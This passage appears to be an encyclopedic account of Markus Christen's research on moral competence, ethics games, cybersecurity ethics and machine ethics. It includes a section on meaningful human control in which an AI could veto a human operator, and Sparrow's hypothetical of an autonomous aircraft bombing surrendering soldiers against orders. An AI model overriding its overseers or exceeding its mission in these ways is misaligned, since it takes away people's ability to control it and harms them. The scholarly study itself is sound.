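| Moral compass | The values and standards that guide a person | A way to bring out the player's convictions, during play or in a discussion afterwards |
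| Moral commitment | The motivation to take moral considerations into account | Moral issues that matter to the game itself |
| Moral sensitivity | The ability to notice what is morally important in a situation | Moral problems that a player can notice or miss |
| Moral problem solving | The ability to reach a decision that fits one's compass, even in a dilemma | Difficult choices, for example under time pressure |
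| Moral resoluteness | The ability to carry out the decision against resistance | Obstacles and temptations |

Moral reasoning falls mostly under problem solving. Training in argument would do little for a medical student who can argue a case perfectly in an exam but doesn't notice, on the ward, that a senior colleague is pushing a patient into a decision, or for another student who notices but says nothing.

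In 1986, the American psychologist James Rest had already proposed a model that went beyond reasoning, with a sequence from perception to decision, motivation and action. Tanner and Christen's main change was to take motivation out of the sequence. In their model, commitment influences every stage, so a person who does not care enough may never see the problem. For the compass, they drew on the work of Darcia Narvaez, Christen's host at Notre Dame. The compass consists of moral "schemas", mental representations that people can be more or less aware of.

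If a skills model's standard is a person's own ends, a determined fanatic could score well. Christen and colleagues recognise that moral people sometimes reject a norm for good reason, and they want researchers to study how people behave when a norm no longer seems to apply. But someone then has to decide which rejections are justified, and the five skills do not provide a way to do so.

The group has done more to measure sensitivity than any other component. In *An advanced measure of moral sensitivity in business*, Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues use vignettes describing situations at work to assess how sensitive people are to moral values and to business values.

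### Games for doctors and managers

Christen and three game designers at the Zurich University of the Arts proposed "Serious Moral Games", video games that measure players' moral competence and may also improve it. They noted that ethics courses have only limited effects on medical students, and suspected that discussing cases gives students too little practice in the underlying psychological skills, whereas a game requires players to act.

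The designers began with existing games. A player of the 1972 tennis game Pong may lose on purpose to be kind to a weaker opponent, but that kindness belongs to the real world, where it is difficult to measure. The designers wanted choices with moral consequences inside the game. In Fable 2, from 2008, for example, good or corrupt deeds change how the player's character looks. But they considered a scale from good to evil too simple for medicine, where values often conflict.

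In their 2014 design, the player is a junior doctor in a city hospital who earns points for experience and popularity with patients, among other things. The hospital changes its official goals without warning, for instance to save money, and the player has to decide whether to go along. The program tracks the five components in the background and occasionally shows players their "moral profile". For later games, *Training Moral Sensitivity Through Video Games*, by Katsarov, Christen and colleagues, assessed the potential of 20 game mechanisms to promote moral sensitivity.

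The medical game, uMed: Your Choice, has been part of teaching in Zurich since 2018. Eichinger and Katsarov describe how it works in *Spielend Medizinethik trainieren* (2022). The player takes the role of a newly qualified doctor and deals with three patients by choosing from written replies and actions. The choices alter the story, and the player gets immediate feedback on how empathetic, principled and efficient they seemed. Medical students play one case before each of three 90-minute classes, write a short report and then discuss it in groups of 10 to 13. The game mainly trains two of the five components: sensitivity, for example by making students aware of their own prejudices and reactions to stress, and resoluteness, by having them practise speaking up. The institute still used it in 2025, according to UZH News.

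In Koboldgames' business game *uFin*, the player is an investigator who has to find out why a company's subsidiary on another planet is making no financial progress. Clues lead to both personal and business problems, and what the player reports to the parent company affects how it restructures the subsidiary.

Tanner, Schmocker and colleagues (2022), in *Educating moral sensitivity in business*, tested uFin by measuring the moral sensitivity of 345 participants with a questionnaire before and after the game. They also tried adding prompts to reflect on one's own thinking and nudges towards helping others. Playing the game alone increased sensitivity. Neither addition improved the result, and in some cases they made it worse. This is good evidence that the game has an effect, although Tanner and Christen were testing an application of their own framework, and a higher score on a questionnaire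 does not guarantee better conduct at work.

The evidence for uMed is thinner. Eichinger and Katsarov report that every study so far had shown positive effects. After less than two hours of play, participants paid more attention to ethical aspects of everyday life and had more respect for patients' autonomy. However, the publications were still in preparation in 2022. Eichinger and Katsarov also say that the game is not a complete ethics course and that most of the learning happens in the discussion afterwards. The uFin result does not contradict this, because an on-screen prompt is a poor substitute for a discussion with classmates.

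Their classroom experience raises a problem for the original plan to measure players' morality. Almost all students first play as they think an ideal doctor would, so their choices show what they believe is right or socially desirable, not necessarily what they would do on a busy ward. Eichinger and Katsarov suggest that teachers ask students to play again in a different role, such as a careerist who wants to look as efficient as possible, and compare how the cases turn out.

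## Ethics of cybersecurity and of automated decisions

A brain stimulator is a small computer, and an intruder might be able to change its settings, so the maker has to secure it. Christen moved on from implants to study computer systems in general, including how to secure them, which decisions to leave to them, and whom to blame when they do harm.

### Value conflicts in cybersecurity

Christen edited *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* (2020) with Bert Gordijn, an ethicist at Dublin City University, and the philosopher Michele Loi. The book is about the values that conflict when people secure computer systems. Ethicists had mostly discussed security as protecting or undermining privacy. The editors described a wider dilemma, in which too much emphasis on security can violate equality, fairness, freedom or privacy, while too little can make citizens lose trust in digital infrastructure and in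 the state.

One of the book's examples is a medical implant that sends data to a receiver. The maker can encrypt the data to keep strangers from reading it, but encryption uses power, so the battery runs down sooner and the patient needs more operations to replace it. The book's chapter on health care relates such conflicts between data security and patient safety to the four principles of medical ethics that Christen had applied to Mr X. Privacy falls under autonomy, and avoiding needless surgery falls under the duty not to harm. Instead of a general solution, the chapter proposes weighing each case anew.

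The book came out of CANVAS (Constructing an Alliance for Value-driven Cybersecurity), a project funded by the European Commission and the Swiss government. CANVAS brought technology developers together with lawyers, ethicists and social scientists, and focused on business, health care, and law enforcement and national security. Its members first reviewed the literature in four white papers, on ethics, law, public attitudes and technology. In the literature on business, they found 27 sources that discussed privacy and only one that discussed usability. The project also produced teaching material and an open online course.

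In their chapter on ethical frameworks, Christen and Loi argued that a list of principles or rights is not enough, because the harms and benefits of security measures are matters of probability. They argued that ethicists also need a theory of which risks people may impose on one another. In the implant case, the extra operations are almost certain, but an attack may never come.

The book's main weakness is that its contributors share no framework. In *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021) compared the lists of principles in several chapters. One chapter lists four (security, privacy, fairness and accountability), the health care chapter lists a different four, and the business chapter lists fifteen. They call this "principle proliferation" and propose five principles from AI ethics instead. These are the four principles of medical ethics plus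 explicability, which roughly means that people can understand a system and know who answers for it.

The criticism is largely fair, since a security officer who reads the whole book has to learn several vocabularies, but the business chapter is a poor example. Its fifteen items are a tally of issues discussed in earlier publications, and the chapter's own analysis relies on a theory about a company's duty of care to its stakeholders. A shorter list would not settle the implant case either, because autonomy would still be a reason for encryption and the duty not to harm would still be a reason against it. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that they want to help people recognise such conflicts, not resolve them.

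### A survey of machines with built-in ethics

The editors of the cybersecurity book thought that autonomous decision-making deserved a volume of its own. Christen was already working on the subject with computer scientists, including the DSI's co-founder Abraham Bernstein. They worked in machine ethics, the attempt to build systems that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) examined what researchers had built so far and which ethical theories they had used. Christen, Bernstein and the computer scientist Cristina Sarasua were among the co-authors.

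They searched eight databases and got 706 results. They kept only papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and described a system in enough detail to build it. After following up related work, they had 49 papers on 48 systems.

They sorted these in three ways, first by type of ethical theory. To explain the main types, they imagined a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him.

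| Type of theory | Why the woman acted well | Entries in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | She followed a duty to help people in distress | 15 |
| Consequentialist | She increased overall well-being, since the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement | 9 |
| Particularist | The details of this case favoured helping; general rules are only rough guides | 2 |
| Virtue ethics | She showed benevolence and courage | 0 |
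| Hybrid | A combination of reasons from different theories | 12 |

In four more entries, whoever sets up the system chooses the theory, and eight fit no category clearly. Virtue ethics is about character, which is hard to translate into a program, whereas a duty already looks like a rule.

The second classification covers how builders put ethics into the machine and how they test it. Programmers write the principles of a "top-down" system, while a "bottom-up" system learns from examples. Some systems do both. The third classification covers the technology, such as formal logic, probability or machine learning. Most systems were top-down, logic was the most common technique, and only about a tenth relied purely on learning.

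Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theories. The team then sent a draft to 45 of the researchers whose systems they had classified. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed with the classification and 12 suggested changes or further references, most of them minor. This check was useful because papers on these systems often leave the underlying theory vague.

The biggest gap was in testing. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Researchers had no benchmarks and did not agree on what the correct output would be. About three out of four systems needed someone to prepare the input by hand, only about 35 per cent explained their decisions, and few researchers published their code. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended that experts in fields such as medicine collect typical cases, with answers they agree on,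 so that builders could use them to test their machines.

The survey's weakness is that it concentrated on theories that programmers had put into a machine explicitly and left out much of the work on learning morality from human data. Large language models have since superseded most of these systems. They accept moral problems in ordinary language, and their developers shape their behaviour mainly by training them on human feedback and written guidelines, not by programming in one ethical theory. Testing is still hard, partly because people disagree about the right answers.

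### Who should have the last word

An automated system that makes ethically good decisions might still leave people with too little influence over it. "Meaningful human control" requires that people continue to know enough about an automated system, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for what it does. The term comes from talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an international treaty. It has remained vague and contested among lawyers, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

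Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, question the usual picture of a human who supervises a machine. Thomas Burri is a legal scholar at the University of St. Gallen, and another co-author, Pascal Vörös, works for armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Theirs is an opinion paper about military, police and rescue missions. They distinguish an oversight level, where someone chooses how to pursue the mission, from an operative level, where someone carries out the tasks. Either level can have a human or an AI system in charge:

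| Oversight | Operation | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | The traditional chain of command |
| Human | AI | The usual subject of debates on meaningful human control |
| AI | Human | The proposed alternative |
| AI | AI | A distant possibility, which the paper leaves aside |

Their example is a drone that appears to be carrying a bomb towards a full sports stadium. Defence drones with net guns can bring it down, but the bomb will probably explode where it lands. Under human oversight, the AI selects the crash site with the lowest expected harm, and an operator confirms or vetoes the choice.

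An operator can veto a mistake only if he sees it coming. In one of the group's experiments, participants watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a computer game, some by a human expert and some by an AI, and predicted whether the spacecraft would land safely or crash. They were right about the human 68 per cent of the time and about the AI 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They also took longer to predict the AI's landings and did not notice that their predictions were less accurate.

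In a second study, participants made rescue and military decisions with advice from an AI or a human expert, or supervised the expert's decisions. They rated the AI higher on trust but lower on moral responsibility. Christen and colleagues concluded that people may be willing to delegate such decisions to a machine they do not see as fully answerable for them. The human supervisor could then become a "moral scapegoat" for errors they had little chance of catching.

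Their alternative reverses the order. The AI supplies information, such as the drone's predicted path, but the human decides before it makes any recommendation. The AI steps in only if it detects signs of stress or a clear mistake, either to advise against the decision or to veto it. Because the human chooses first and can still act against the AI's advice, the person blamed for a bad outcome is someone who really made the decision.

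They illustrate the difference with a park. Under human oversight, the AI chooses the park because few people are there. The hurried operator does not check, and the bomb kills children at a kindergarten's garden party. With the roles reversed, the operator looks at who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people are likely to die. The AI recommends the park, but the operator has the final say.

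The comparison is uneven, because only the second operator has time to look. Someone too rushed to question a machine's choice may also be too rushed to resist its objection. The landing experiment does not support the reversal either. It shows that people are poor at foreseeing an AI's errors, but the proposal depends on an AI foreseeing people's errors well. Christen and colleagues list this as the first of several conditions to check, and they did not test the arrangement themselves.

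They also don't specify when a human may override the veto. If the operator can always override it, the AI only gives advice, and "control" is the wrong word. Otherwise, the machine has made the decision, and the original problem of responsibility returns.

People still make the more familiar demand that humans control AI. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control in the US Department of Defense, now taking large language models into account.

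### Blame for a robot's war crime

Christen and Kneer investigated the psychological question of whether people would blame the human in charge. The philosophical debate starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. In 2004 Matthias argued that neither the designers nor the users of a learning machine may have enough control over it. This creates a "responsibility gap", a harm for which it seems no one can fairly be blamed.

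Robert Sparrow gave the best-known example in 2007, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argued that the programmer and the commander did not make that decision, and that nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer. He concluded that such weapons should be prohibited. In 2016, John Danaher argued that people will still want to punish someone, and called the resulting mismatch a "retribution gap".

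Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's story into an experiment in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. This left 307 participants, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. All of them read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and a pilot who instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible.

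Participants judged the act about equally wrong in both versions. The robot's average score for moral responsibility was significantly above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. The table shows the difference in moral responsibility ratings between the two versions as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A value of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The figures for all participants come from the draft version, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023).

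| Comparison | US | Japan | Germany | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot more responsible than robot pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| General more responsible after sending the robot than after sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Difference in the average for pilot and general together (not significant) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

When a robot replaced the human pilot, part of the responsibility moved to General Smith, and the average for the two stayed roughly the same. This fits the worry about scapegoats in the 2023 paper, although the general sent the aircraft out and did not supervise its choice of target.

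Sparrow had written that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these participants blamed both the general and the machine. The psychological claim that people cannot find anyone to blame is therefore wrong. Sparrow's main claim, however, was that nobody can be blamed *justly*, and no survey of opinions can refute that. If he is right, commanders will take blame they do not deserve. If he is wrong and the commander is at fault, some of the blame may go to a machine that cannot bear it. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could exploit this by steering blame towards the machine.

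Their account of the general is confusing in one place. In discussing the implications, they write that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command who work with an autonomous system instead of another human. But in their own data, the general was rated more responsible when he sent the robot. They did find that he was still rated less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.

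The more serious weakness is that the experiment has no question about punishment. Participants rated responsibility, and one can hold someone responsible without wanting retribution. In notes to the draft, Kneer and Christen concede that the psychological evidence on whether people are retributive is mixed, and that theories of retribution mainly concern punishment and may not apply to blame, but they set both points aside. The wording of the story may also have influenced the ratings, because a machine that takes "its own decisions" already sounds like someone to hold responsible. Kneer and Christen call for other scenarios and more varied countries, since all three in the study are rich, industrialised democracies.

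### Public views on autonomous weapons

Christen raised these questions publicly before he ran the experiments. In the 2018 portrait, Stöcklin presents autonomous weapons as the clearest sign that digitalisation is a moral matter, and asks whether people can delegate life-and-death decisions to systems they have created. "It's time we had a debate about the interactions between humans and autonomous technology," Christen said. He described digitalisation as primarily a societal rather than a technological issue.

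He called only for a debate, while Sparrow wanted a prohibition. In his research he likewise treats AI in security as something that is coming and examines how to divide the decisions and the responsibility. He had already co-written a scheme for evaluating the ethical use of autonomous robots in security in 2017. Armasuisse helped pay for both the machine ethics survey and the blame experiment. A defence agency has an obvious interest in how to use such systems responsibly and less interest in whether to use them at all, though its funding is no reason to doubt the results.

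Christen has made no known statement in 2025 or 2026 on the risks or regulation of advanced AI, and it is unclear whether he took part in the DSI's panel on military AI in April 2026. The closest is a passage in the 2023 paper, where Christen and colleagues call the idea of "fully autonomous" or "superintelligent" systems, entirely independent of human decisions, "beside the point", because humans always design a system, train it and choose whether to use it. That is true, but it does not answer the worry about control, because people may be unable to stop a system they have built and switched on.
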